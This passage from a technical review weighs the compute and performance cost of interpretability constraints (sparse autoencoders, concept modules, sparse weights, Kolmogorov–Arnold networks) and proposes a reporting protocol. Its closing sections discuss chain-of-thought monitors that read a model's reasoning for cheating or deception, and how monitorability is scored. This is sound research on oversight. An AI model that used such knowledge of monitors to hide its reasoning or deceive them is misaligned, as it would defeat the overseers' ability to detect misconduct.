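Other improvements change the SAE's design. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) start with a trained SAE and replace its fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials. After 4 to 25 minutes of further training on one consumer graphics card, the new SAEs had lower reconstruction errors and raised the model's loss less when their reconstructions replaced its activations, with the same number of active units. Brzozowski and Chung require each unit's encoder and decoder directions to have a dot product of one.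 In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this nearly eliminated dead units and improved the recovered loss. Because such improvements keep appearing, the loss increase measured with an older SAE is better read as a result for that SAE than as the lowest possible increase for its number of active units.

### The compute behind an SAE

Reading an SAE's units without feeding its reconstruction back into the model avoids the loss from replacing activations, but it still takes compute. For the SAEs that Chen and colleagues inserted into Llama-3.1-8B, computing 131,072 units from a residual stream of 4,096 numbers takes about 540 million multiplications per token, which adds about 7% to the model's compute. Reading an SAE of this size at each of the model's 32 layers would take about 17 billion multiplications per token, roughly tripling the total compute.

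Training SAEs takes far more resources, especially for a complete set. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, saved about 20 pebibytes of activations and produced hundreds of billions of SAE parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five newer Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with units that span several layers. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce this second release, around five times as much as for the first.

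Other researchers can use these collections without repeating the training, so the compute per study falls as more people use them. Better software also speeds up training. Zhuo and colleagues made each step 2.9 times as fast by computing only the contributions of active units when rebuilding the MLP outputs. A fixed number of active units per token made this easier, because the number of contributions is known in advance.

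## How the cost changes as models grow

Most of the performance penalties described so far were measured in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Whether anyone could afford an interpretable frontier model depends on how those penalties change with size. A constraint that doubles the compute needed at 1 billion parameters might double it, multiply it by ten, or barely increase it at 1 trillion.

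### Three patterns

On the compute-optimal curve, an unconstrained model's loss is

L(C) = E + K·C^(−g).

A constraint can change this curve in three basic ways:

- It can waste the same share of compute at every scale, so that L = E + K·(C/m)^(−g). With m = 2, the constrained model always performs like an unconstrained one trained with half the compute.
- It can change the exponent, so that L = E + K′·C^(−h). If h is smaller than g, the compute penalty grows in proportion to C^(1 − h/g). An exponent 10% lower doubles the penalty with every thousandfold increase in compute. If h is larger than g, the penalty shrinks and the two curves eventually cross.
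- It can change the irreducible loss, so that L = E + δ + K·C^(−g). The gap then stays at δ nats.

The table shows a hypothetical constraint that adds 0.10 nats to the loss when the baseline's loss is 2.70. Each cell gives the loss gap in nats and the compute penalty, calculated using the Chinchilla values.

| Baseline compute | Baseline loss | Constant multiple | Exponent 10% lower | Floor 0.10 nats higher |
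|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.100, 1.85× | 0.100, 1.85× | 0.100, 1.85× |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.070, 1.85× | 0.098, 2.3× | 0.100, 2.4× |
| 86 | 2.20 | 0.050, 1.85× | 0.090, 2.9× | 0.100, 3.2× |
| 2,200 | 2.00 | 0.031, 1.85× | 0.073, 4.0× | 0.100, 6.2× |

If a constraint raises loss by a constant 0.10 nats, the extra compute needed to offset it grows as models improve. At a loss of 2.70, the baseline is 1.01 nats above the floor of 1.69, and the gap is a tenth of that distance. At 2.00, the baseline is only 0.31 nats above the floor, and the same gap is about a third of the distance. The constrained model would need nearly 13 times the baseline's compute to reach a loss of 2.00.

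The compute penalty can grow even when the loss gap shrinks, as in the column with the lower exponent. This happened in the 24-layer top-k language models of Takahashi and colleagues. Doubling the width of the residual stream reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.22 nats, but the wider baseline also had a lower loss, so the compute penalty calculated with the Chinchilla values rose from about 5.8 to 9.2.

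The lower exponent and the higher floor are hard to tell apart over a short range of compute. After a tenfold increase, the gaps they produce differ by only 0.002 nats.

### Guide Labs' test

The most direct test comes from Guide Labs, which trained four families of models to fit scaling laws. One was autoregressive, predicting one token at a time, another was a diffusion family like Steerling-8B, and the other two were these same designs with the concept module added. All the runs used the same data, optimizer and peak learning rate, and the transformers ranged from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters without the module.

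The researchers ran an IsoFLOP comparison for each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. They fitted a simple power law, L = a·C^s, to the best loss at each budget. This law has no term for irreducible loss, so its exponent s is not the same quantity as g above. They estimated the irreducible loss separately by fitting the Chinchilla formula to all the runs. The table gives the results with 90% intervals.

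| Family | Budgets (FLOPs) | Exponent of loss, s | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

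Guide Labs concludes that the module imposes "a small per-backbone offset on compute-optimal scaling, not a scaling tax". In its June 2026 announcement, it describes models with and without concepts as having "the same slope and a small constant gap".

This version of the module has a residual, so the study tests one of the mildest constraints covered here, and its results provide little evidence about a strict bottleneck.

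### Is the offset fixed?

A fixed offset would not necessarily be good news. If it means a constant number of nats, the compute penalty grows.

The claim that interpretability is a "fixed tax" goes back to Ismail and colleagues, who trained three sizes of each model family in 2025 and found that the fitted lines of log loss against log compute were parallel. They used the whole loss, including the irreducible part, so parallel lines mean that the loss is higher by a constant percentage. With the Chinchilla values, making up a constant 3% increase in loss takes 1.65 times the compute at 2.70 nats and 3.2 times at 2.00.

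In both pairs of 2026 exponents, however, loss falls faster with the concept module, so the fitted lines aren't parallel. The intervals for the exponents don't overlap. Suppose an ordinary autoregressive model has a loss of 3.10 nats at 10^19 FLOPs and the version with concepts has 3.25. The fitted exponents would bring them to 2.70 and 2.77 at 10^20, so the gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.07 nats. If the version with concepts needed a constant multiple of the ordinary model's compute, the gap would be about 0.10. In this example, the exponents imply that the compute penalty is falling, which is better than Guide Labs claims. Guide Labs plots the measured losses but doesn't tabulate them, so the actual penalty is hard to calculate.

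Extending these lines far is unreliable. If the loss with concepts were 5% higher at 10^20 FLOPs, the autoregressive lines would meet at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, and beyond that the constraint would lower the loss.

The fitted irreducible losses can't be taken literally. They too imply that, with unlimited parameters and data, the concept module would lower the loss, by 0.66 nats in autoregressive models and 0.72 in diffusion models. But an unconstrained transformer can produce the same hidden states and pass them to the same kind of output layer, so its best possible loss can't be higher. More likely, the models with concepts were catching up over the tested range, and the formula treated this temporary effect as permanent.

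The intervals are also wide. In the June version, the intervals for the two autoregressive floors didn't overlap. In the August version, the interval for models with concepts is wider, and the two now overlap.

Each family of models covers much less than the three orders of magnitude of compute that Guide Labs reports for the experiments. The largest compute budget is 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models (about 1.2 orders of magnitude) and 31 times for those with concepts (about 1.5). Guide Labs sensibly started the concept families at a higher budget, because the module is larger than the smallest transformers and made the estimates at the lowest budget unreliable. However, the ranges overlap only from 10^19 to 10^20, so the families can be compared directly over only a tenfold range.

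Other results suggest that the intervals understate the uncertainty. The intervals reflect how far the measured losses scatter around the fitted curves, so they don't account for anything that affects a whole family of models, such as a poorly suited learning rate. Adding concepts made the best model size grow faster with compute in autoregressive models (the exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.62) but more slowly in diffusion models (it fell from 0.63 to 0.50). However, an appendix gives the diffusion exponent with concepts as 0.503 in a table and 0.686 in the text, and the higher figure would mean that the exponent rose in diffusion models too.

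Another problem is that researchers can't calculate diffusion losses exactly. They estimate an upper bound by hiding random parts of a text and averaging the loss on the hidden tokens. Guide Labs tried four ways of doing this on the same diffusion models without concepts, and the fitted irreducible loss ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 nats. The exponent ranged from −0.071 to −0.039, a wider spread than the difference between the families with and without concepts. Using the same method for models with and without concepts makes the comparison fairer, but the difference might change with another method.

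### What the 8B model adds

Guide Labs also used the fit for diffusion models with concepts to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B, which was trained with about 250 times the largest compute budget in the sweep. The actual loss was 2.72 nats. The simple power law predicted 2.25, and the Chinchilla formula, which allows for a floor on the loss, came closer at 2.61.

An error of 0.11 nats is small for such a long extrapolation, but it may be as large as the cost the study was meant to measure. With the Chinchilla values, which come from a different kind of model, the difference between 2.61 and 2.72 nats corresponds to about twice the compute.

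More importantly, the forecast doesn't involve the baseline. It shows that the loss of small models with concepts helps predict the loss of a large one, but Steerling-8B still has no matched baseline.

The fits for the ordinary diffusion models can't serve as that baseline, because their irreducible loss of 2.66 is higher than the 2.61 forecast for Steerling-8B. Together, the two fits imply that Steerling-8B should have beaten an ordinary diffusion model of any size trained on any amount of text. Steerling-8B was also trained on a different mixture of data, with a different schedule for hiding tokens, so some of the 0.11 nats may be unrelated to scaling.

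### The burden on small models

Guide Labs has a plausible explanation for the steeper exponents. Models of every size have the same number of concepts as Steerling-8B. This raises loss most in the smallest models, so the curve looks steeper than it would among large models.

The module grows more slowly than the rest of the model because doubling the width of the hidden state roughly doubles the module's size but quadruples the size of each transformer layer. The last column uses Guide Labs' formula for training FLOPs.

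| Parameters without module | Parameters with module | Module's share | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 82.8 million | 89% | 191% |
| 86.5 million | 190.5 million | 55% | 52% |
| 198 million | 319 million | 38% | 31% |
| 401 million | 540 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.51 billion | 1.72 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 5.69 billion | 6.01 billion | 5% | 4% |

The share is about 4% at Steerling-8B's size. This alone would make the compute penalty shrink as models grow, even if the concepts never affected how well a model learns.

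It doesn't seem to explain the whole trend, though. By the Chinchilla values, the best model sizes in the sweep range from roughly 200 million to 1 billion parameters, so the extra compute falls from about 30% to 12%. That would change the autoregressive exponent from −0.060 to about −0.063, roughly a quarter of the way to the measured −0.070. The rest might come from the difficulty of learning so many concepts alongside ordinary text prediction in a small model, or from errors in the fits.

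If Guide Labs is right about the library, the gap should narrow quickly at first and then level off as the module becomes a small part of the model. The experiments don't show whether it would level off near zero or at a lasting penalty that the burden on small models has so far hidden.

### Does interpretability improve with size?

A constant performance penalty is easier to justify if larger models are also more interpretable. In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), four measures of the concept module improve with compute. Larger models detect labeled concepts better and keep known and unknown concepts more separate, while more training text mainly brings each concept's vector closer to its name. A developer therefore can't optimize every measure with one compute budget, and the model with the lowest loss is a compromise among them.

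Forecasts for Steerling-8B were close on three of the four measures. The fourth was the overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better. The formula based on total compute predicted an overlap of 2.16, and the actual value was 1.55, which Guide Labs presents as better than expected. But the more detailed formula, which treats parameters and tokens separately, predicted 0.62, so the actual result was much worse than that forecast.

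### Trends for other constraints

The clearest evidence for a constant multiple comes from research on efficiency. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models and 112 image classifiers with none, 50%, 75% or 87.5% of their weights set to zero. Their results fit the formula

L = (p·(1 − S)^q + r)/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where S is the share of zeros and N is the number of nonzero weights. For any given S, the expression in brackets is a single number, so sparsity multiplies the size term by the same factor in small and large models. It leaves the data term, the exponents and the floor unchanged. Changing only that factor amounts to a constant multiple of compute. The formula also predicted the loss of a larger language model fairly well, one with 2.3 billion parameters that the researchers pruned to 75% zeros.

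These models were far less sparse than the transformers of Gao and colleagues, in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Frantar and colleagues' formula doesn't capture the slightly worse results they sometimes saw when only one weight in 64 remained. The formula may therefore not apply to the sparsity levels that produced the most readable circuits.

Wang and colleagues, who developed Q-Sparse, argue that the gap between models with sparse activations and dense models shrinks with size, and that a large enough sparse model can match a dense one. But in their formula, setting a given share of activations to zero has the same effect on loss as shrinking the model by a certain percentage, and that percentage is the same at 300 million parameters as at 7 billion. The gap in nats shrinks only because the same percentage change in size affects loss less in larger models. They assumed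 that sparse and dense models share one scaling exponent, so their fit could not have shown whether the equivalent percentage changes with size.

The table puts these trends beside those from earlier sections.

| Constraint | Study | Sizes | Compared with | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights, up to 87.5% zeros | Frantar and colleagues | 1.3 to 85 million nonzero weights (language) | Dense models with as many nonzero weights | Constant factor |
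| Sparse weights, up to 99.9% zeros | Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Sparse models of other sizes | Better frontier; trend in compute penalty unknown |
| Sparse activations, fixed share | Wang and colleagues | 300 million to 7 billion parameters | Dense models of the same size | Smaller gap in nats; constant size penalty by assumption |
| Top-k residual stream, 64 entries | Takahashi and colleagues | 8 to 24 layers | Ordinary models of the same shape | Gap grows with depth, from 0.09 to over 0.2 nats |
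| SoLU with LayerNorm | Elhage and colleagues | 1 to 64 layers | Ordinary models, by equivalent size | No clear trend; without LayerNorm, larger penalty in larger models |
| Tiny linear experts | Schug | Up to 4 billion parameters | Other designs at equal compute | No clear penalty at any budget |
| Nonnegative weights and activations | Inoue and colleagues | 1 or 5 hidden layers | Unconstrained networks with other settings | Near-chance accuracy at 5 layers, probably a training failure |
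| Image concept bottlenecks | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | Same backbone without concepts | Similar gap |
| Concept module with residual | Guide Labs | 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters | Models without concepts, at partly different budgets | Gap seems to narrow |
| SAE reconstructions, 64 active units | Delisle and Tan | 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (Pythia) | Same model without the SAE | No steady trend |
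| SAE reconstructions, 32 active units | Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | A series of models with GPT-4's design | SAEs with equal reconstruction error | Larger models need more units |

Only the tiny-expert and concept-module studies compare models at equal compute across several budgets, and neither tests a strict constraint at large scale. The other rows report different comparisons. For example, Frantar and colleagues found that sparser models had lower losses at an equal number of nonzero weights, because those weights could go in more places. Sparse models would normally do worse than dense models of the same total size.

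### Why the trends differ

Some constraints add a fixed amount of work, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the rest of the model grows. The clearest example is Guide Labs' concept library, which adds a fixed amount of computation per token. Labeling a fixed amount of training text is another.

The concept module acts only once, just before the output, but other constraints apply at every layer, so their effects can build up with depth. This may be why the gap in the top-k models more than doubled between 8 and 24 layers but hardly changed when the layers became wider.

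Better chips could reduce the extra compute needed to train models with sparse weights, but would mostly not change how that extra compute grows with model size. Frantar and colleagues calculated training compute for ordinary hardware and for ideal hardware that skips zeros perfectly. If 75% of the weights end up as zeros, training takes 4 times as much compute on ordinary hardware as training a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, and about 2.1 times as much on ideal hardware. Both factors are the same for small and large models.

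The number of features may matter most in very large models. If a larger model represents more features, a fixed limit of 64 active entries or 33,732 named concepts excludes a growing share of them. A designer can avoid this by fixing a percentage instead, as Frantar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did, but then the explanation grows with the model. With 87.5% zeros, a model with 1 billion weights has 125 million connections to explain, and one with 1 trillion has 125 billion. The evidence for a constant penalty comes from percentage constraints, which become looser in absolute terms as the model grows.

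## How to report the cost

The scaling studies used such different baselines that nobody can rank their penalties. Researchers could make future results comparable by reporting the same few items each time.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A baseline with equal data, compute and tuning effort | Mistaking better settings or a bigger budget for an effect of the constraint |
| Several seeds per model, with intervals | Mistaking luck for a cost |
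| Three or more model sizes | Applying a penalty from small models to large ones |
| The whole capability-interpretability frontier | Choosing the one point that flatters the method |
| Cost and interpretability measured on the same checkpoint | Pairing the accuracy of a loosely constrained model with the readability of a strict one |
| A test of interpretability that training did not optimize | Treating the constraint itself as proof that it worked |
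| Every path around the constraint, and how much of the prediction it carries | Crediting the readable parts with predictions they did not make |
| Training compute, inference compute, memory, labelling and analysis as separate figures | Lowering one cost by raising another that nobody counts |

### Equal tuning effort

Every training run depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A researcher who tries thirty settings for a new design and one for the baseline will often find a performance gap even if the two designs are equally good.

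Research on optimizers, the programs that update the weights, shows how large this effect can be. Many papers claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers at four model sizes. The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

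Many of the compute penalties calculated for interpretability constraints are no larger than the claimed speedups. Suppose a constraint really requires 1.4 times the compute. If poor settings make the baseline use 1.4 times as much compute as it needs, the measured penalty disappears. If the constrained model has the poor settings instead, the measured penalty is 1.4 × 1.4, or 1.96 times the compute.

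Tuning two models with equal effort can lead to different settings for each. Gao and colleagues found that transformers with sparser weights need higher learning rates, so they divided the rate by the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Under this rule, a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 gets a learning rate about 32 times that of a fully dense model of the same size. A sparse model trained with the dense model's learning rate would look worse than it is. A report should therefore state how many settings the researchers tried for each model and over what ranges.

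### A fairer comparison that reversed a claim

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) replace each weight with a learned curve that a person can plot. Early results suggested that they could also outperform ordinary fully connected networks. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) objected in *KAN or MLP* that those comparisons had not matched the networks' parameters or FLOPs.

The choice between the two matters a great deal. Each curve is a spline, a chain of short polynomials. With G intervals and polynomials of degree K, one connection has G + K + 3 parameters and needs

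9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3 FLOPs.

For G = 5 and K = 3, a KAN connection has 11 parameters and uses 262 FLOPs, while an ordinary connection has one parameter and uses two FLOPs. With equal parameter counts, the KAN therefore uses about 12 times as much compute. *PowerMLP* (2024) likewise gives more than 20 FLOPs per parameter for KANs and less than two for ordinary networks.

Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks on eight tasks of fitting a mathematical formula. KANs did better on seven when both had the same number of parameters. At equal FLOPs, KANs did better on two and worse on one, and the rest were about even. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, KANs seemed slightly better at equal parameters and slightly worse at equal FLOPs. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight machine learning datasets and on all the image and audio tasks.

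The clearest reversal was in how much the networks forgot of earlier tasks. The original KAN paper had reported that KANs were better at learning tasks one after another, based on tests with simple one-dimensional functions. Yu and colleagues taught a KAN and an ordinary network, each with about 400,000 parameters, three groups of handwritten digits in turn. The ordinary network finished with an average accuracy of 75.6%, while the KAN finished with 31.7% and got every digit from the first two groups wrong.

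KANs also lost their advantage on formulas when compared with a better baseline. Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks a spline as their activation function, and these networks matched or beat KANs on all eight tasks. Someone who tested only the usual activation functions would have attributed the benefit to the KAN's whole architecture, when it came from the splines.

The fairer comparison records the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which inflates the result because it picks the highest of many noisy scores. More attempts inflate it more. For the machine learning datasets, the listed options allow 24 combinations for ordinary networks and 288 for KANs at each learning rate. If all the settings were equally good and each score had a random error of half a percentage point, the best of 24 would be about 1.0 point too high and the best of 288 about 1.4. This bias favours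 KANs, so it can't explain why they performed worse. Researchers can avoid it by choosing settings on one set of data and reporting accuracy on another.

Tuning each design separately can also produce models of very different sizes. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found that the best ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, but much larger. The researchers therefore also compared the KAN with ordinary networks of about its size. Reporting both comparisons is useful because the first shows how much accuracy a developer gives up when size doesn't matter, and the second comes closer to isolating the effect of the design.

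### Seeds, sizes and the frontier

A seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Suppose three pairs of runs, each with its own seed, give loss gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 nats. The average is 0.10, but with three pairs the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. At a baseline loss of 2.70, the Chinchilla values convert this interval to a compute penalty between 1.4 and 2.5. Five pairs with the same spread would narrow that range to between 1.6 and 2.1.

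Interpretability scores need intervals too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for automated explanations, which had an average score of 0.839. For one version of targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the threshold was 0.083 and the average score was only 0.094.

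Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On nine measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have reported a best variant determined largely by chance.

Large models are too expensive to train many times. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the small runs, use their spread as a rough guide to the uncertainty of the large run, and report that the uncertainty was estimated this way.

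Testing at least three model sizes shows whether the penalty changes with scale. A straight line fits any two points, so two sizes can't show whether a trend is levelling off. Testing only one size can be misleading, since the speedup of 1.4 that Wen and Hall found at 100 million parameters mostly vanishes at 1.2 billion.

At each size, the researcher should also vary the strength of the constraint. If one method has a loss of 2.75 nats with circuits of 50 connections and another has 2.70 nats with 80, neither is clearly better. Plotting loss against the number of connections for both methods would show which has the lower loss at 50 connections and which at 80.

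Comparisons of SAEs can depend so much on the level of sparsity that an advocate of almost any design could find a favourable one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs at several levels. With fewer than 100 active units, the designs differed clearly in how well they preserved the model's predictions. Between 100 and 500, most were about equal. The oldest design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, was worst on several tests but best at detecting a concept with a single unit when more than 200 units were active.

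### Measuring the gain and the cost together

Researchers should measure interpretability and performance on the same layer of the same trained model. In nonnegative contrastive learning, for instance, reporting an earlier layer's accuracy with the final output's readability would describe a combination that neither layer provides.

The measured cost also depends on the stage of training. Longer training lowered the loss of sparse transformers but generally enlarged their circuits, so combining the smaller circuits of an early checkpoint with the lower loss of the final one would understate the cost.

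To measure the loss caused by an SAE, SAEBench feeds the SAE's reconstruction into the model. For some interpretability tests, including TPP, it adds the reconstruction error back after changing the SAE's units, so information that the SAE missed is still present. This is reasonable, because a large error could otherwise hide the effect of the change. But anyone reporting both results should state that these interpretability tests were run with the missing information and the loss was measured without it.

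The test of interpretability should also differ from what the training rewarded. If training limits a model to 64 active neurons, counting active neurons only confirms that the limit worked. Four kinds of measure are common, and each can satisfy this rule under some conditions.

Circuit size should count nodes rather than connections if training limits the number of nonzero weights, because that limit automatically reduces the number of connections. Gao and colleagues also ran a test with two-valued nodes, which their training did not optimize. Its trend was generally the opposite of the trend in circuit size, so reporting only one measure would have hidden the disagreement.

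**Blinded human ratings** come closest to measuring what interpretability is supposed to mean. Raters must not know which model a neuron came from, and they must rate enough neurons. They would need about 450 neurons from each model, instead of 60, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 33% to 42%, the difference measured in the largest SoLU models. Rating all 900 neurons at one to two minutes each would take 15 to 30 hours.

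**Automated explanation scores** require far fewer resources. In SAEBench, a language model describes what activates a unit, and a judge uses the description to predict which of 14 passages will activate it. Ten are random, so a judge that always predicted "no" would be right about 71% of the time. This makes a score of 0.84 less impressive than it sounds. A report should state this baseline and the score of an untrained model, since Chanin cites work in which random features matched trained SAEs on this kind of test.

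**Intervention tests** change one thing and check whether the right part of the model responds. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of bird images that differ in a single attribute, such as a plain or striped belly. They used labelled images to match SAE units to "striped belly", then calculated how often these units switched on when the stripes appeared, minus how often they switched off. If the units switched on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, the score would be 0.55.

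Klotz and colleagues report that, of the measures they tested, only the intervention score and their score for matching units to labels reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to have lower intervention scores. Because a larger dictionary has more units that could fit the labels by chance, the researchers also subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

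Intervention tests can fail too. SAEBench's spurious correlation removal (SCR) test deletes units to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. When Chanin tested SCR on artificial data with known true features, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin's audit recommends against using SCR or targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Karvonen found lower SCR scores after a short final stage of SAE training, but given these problems, the lower scores are weak evidence that the stage made the units less useful.

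### Paths around the constraint

A path around the constraint may be an unreadable residual, a later normalization step, or information leaking through concept scores. For every path that can be removed separately, two figures are useful:

- The rise in loss, and the share of predictions that change, when researchers replace the path's output with its average in the finished model.
- The loss of a model trained without the path from the start.

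Removing the path from the finished model may exaggerate how necessary the path is, because the model never learned to work without it. Training a model without the path gives a fairer estimate of the path's value, but the estimate is for a different model.

Gao and colleagues trained a model without their dense table of common token pairs and found that its loss was higher, but they don't report what share of the finished model's predictions comes from the table. That share matters because predictions from the table are not evidence that the sparse circuits work well, even though the table is readable.

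Adjustments made during analysis belong in the same part of a report. After reducing a model to a circuit, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the circuit's final scores to fit the task better. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### Keeping the costs separate

A single figure for "extra compute" doesn't show who needs it or how often. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares KANs with ordinary networks on 12 datasets and reports model size, training time and prediction time separately. On standard tasks, KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. They took more than 30 seconds to train, while ordinary networks rarely took more than five. One prediction often took a KAN over 100 milliseconds, compared with 3 for an ordinary network. For a model that makes millions of predictions, slower prediction matters far more than an extra half a minute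 of training.

Separate figures also show when a method shifts a cost instead of removing it. In prover-verifier games, a language model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Earlier work found that this training reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 80% to 60%, a loss called the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train one model to solve each problem and another to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. Their solver reached 57.0% and the full system 56.9%, while a model trained the older way reached 22.3%.

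The loss in accuracy has almost disappeared, but every answer now requires two models to write a solution, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Reporting the compute used for inference would show this. Kim and Lee also acknowledge that they did not test readability on people. They trained the rewriting model by rewarding it for convincing the checker, so the checker's scores couldn't serve as independent evidence that readability improved.

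The analysis itself can take a long time. *SAEBench* states in its text that testing one SAE takes about 65 minutes on a consumer graphics card, but its table gives 110. The 45-minute difference matches the time listed for one test, RAVEL, so the shorter figure probably leaves that test out. At 110 minutes each, testing 200 SAEs would take more than 360 hours.

A report can also state which costs remain unknown. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a penalty that stops units from being active together. The paper reports no loss of quality, but adds that the model may become worse at combining familiar parts in new ways, an effect the study did not measure.

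### How others state the cost

SAEBench already follows much of this protocol. Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs in their main comparison on identical data in the same order, aimed for six levels of sparsity, and did not combine their eight measures into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary. But they held the number of training tokens constant rather than the compute. Their largest dictionaries have 16 times as many units as the smallest and took roughly 16 times the compute to train, so any benefit of width in this comparison is partly due to the extra compute.

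Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can require more compute. Many current models write out a chain of thought before answering, and a second model, the monitor, can read it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a choice between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller one can be equally capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more compute per answer. The post calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

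The tax can be expressed as extra compute or as lost capability. Suppose the large model scores 70% with one unit of compute and the small model needs three units for the same score. The tax is then two units of compute. If the large model would score 74% with three units, the tax could also be expressed as four percentage points. Both figures describe the same gap, so a report should specify which one it uses.

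In other respects the comparison is a good example for interpretability research to follow. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, ran each at many levels of reasoning effort, and plotted monitorability against capability for all of them. The post also states the main weakness, which is that each model was trained only once. One medium-sized model was a clear outlier, possibly by chance.

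The usual score in this field multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks this score and task performance together during training, as the same-checkpoint rule requires.

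Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, add a rule for when to withhold a score. Some of their tests give the model a hint and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Random variation can look like an effect even when the hint has none, so they use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect exists and the other 40% to measure how well the monitor detects it. If fewer than 10% of the problems show an effect, they report no score. An earlier analysis had shown monitorability falling late in one training run, but under the new rule there was too little signal to support that finding.

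OpenAI has promised to include these results in the reports for its future frontier reasoning models. Another developer used the released tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), applying the same monitor to its own model and a competitor's. Shared tests make scores comparable, but they measure a cost only if one of the models is a matched baseline.

### A completed form

The form below covers Gao and colleagues' study of weight-sparse transformers, which reports more than most.

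| Item | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | As few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero; usually 1 in 4 activations nonzero | |
| Baseline | Dense transformers with similar pretraining loss | Comparison at equal compute |
| Data | Up to 35 billion tokens of Python code; only the simpler part in some small experiments | |
| Tuning | Learning rate tuned for every experiment; many other settings tested | Tuning effort spent on the dense baseline |
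| Seeds | Dense models with different seeds, in one check of losses on individual tokens | Repeated sparse runs; intervals for the penalty |
| Sizes | Several widths, up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Compute penalty at each size |
| Frontier | Loss against circuit size, for varying sparsity and total size | |
| Interpretability gain | Circuits with about 16 times fewer connections at equal loss | Blinded human ratings |
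| Independent test | Two-valued nodes, with noisy results that favour less sparse models | |
| Same checkpoint | Loss and circuit size measured on the same models | Compute penalty of the pair behind the 16-fold figure |
| Paths around the constraint | Dense table of token pairs; higher loss without it | Share of predictions that depend on the table |
| Training compute | 100 to 1,000 times that of a comparable dense model | Breakdown by cause |
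| Inference compute and memory | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Memory |
| Labelling | No concept labels; 20 tasks written by hand; about a researcher-day for each of three circuits | Time spent writing the tasks |
| Analysis compute | 256 search runs per model and task | FLOPs or hours per run |

Gao and colleagues released the weights of their sparse models, so anyone could measure how much the predictions depend on the table of token pairs. Intervals for the compute penalty would require new training runs. The "same checkpoint" row also needs more work, because the 16-fold gain comes from one pair of models, while the range of 100 to 1,000 describes sparse models in general.
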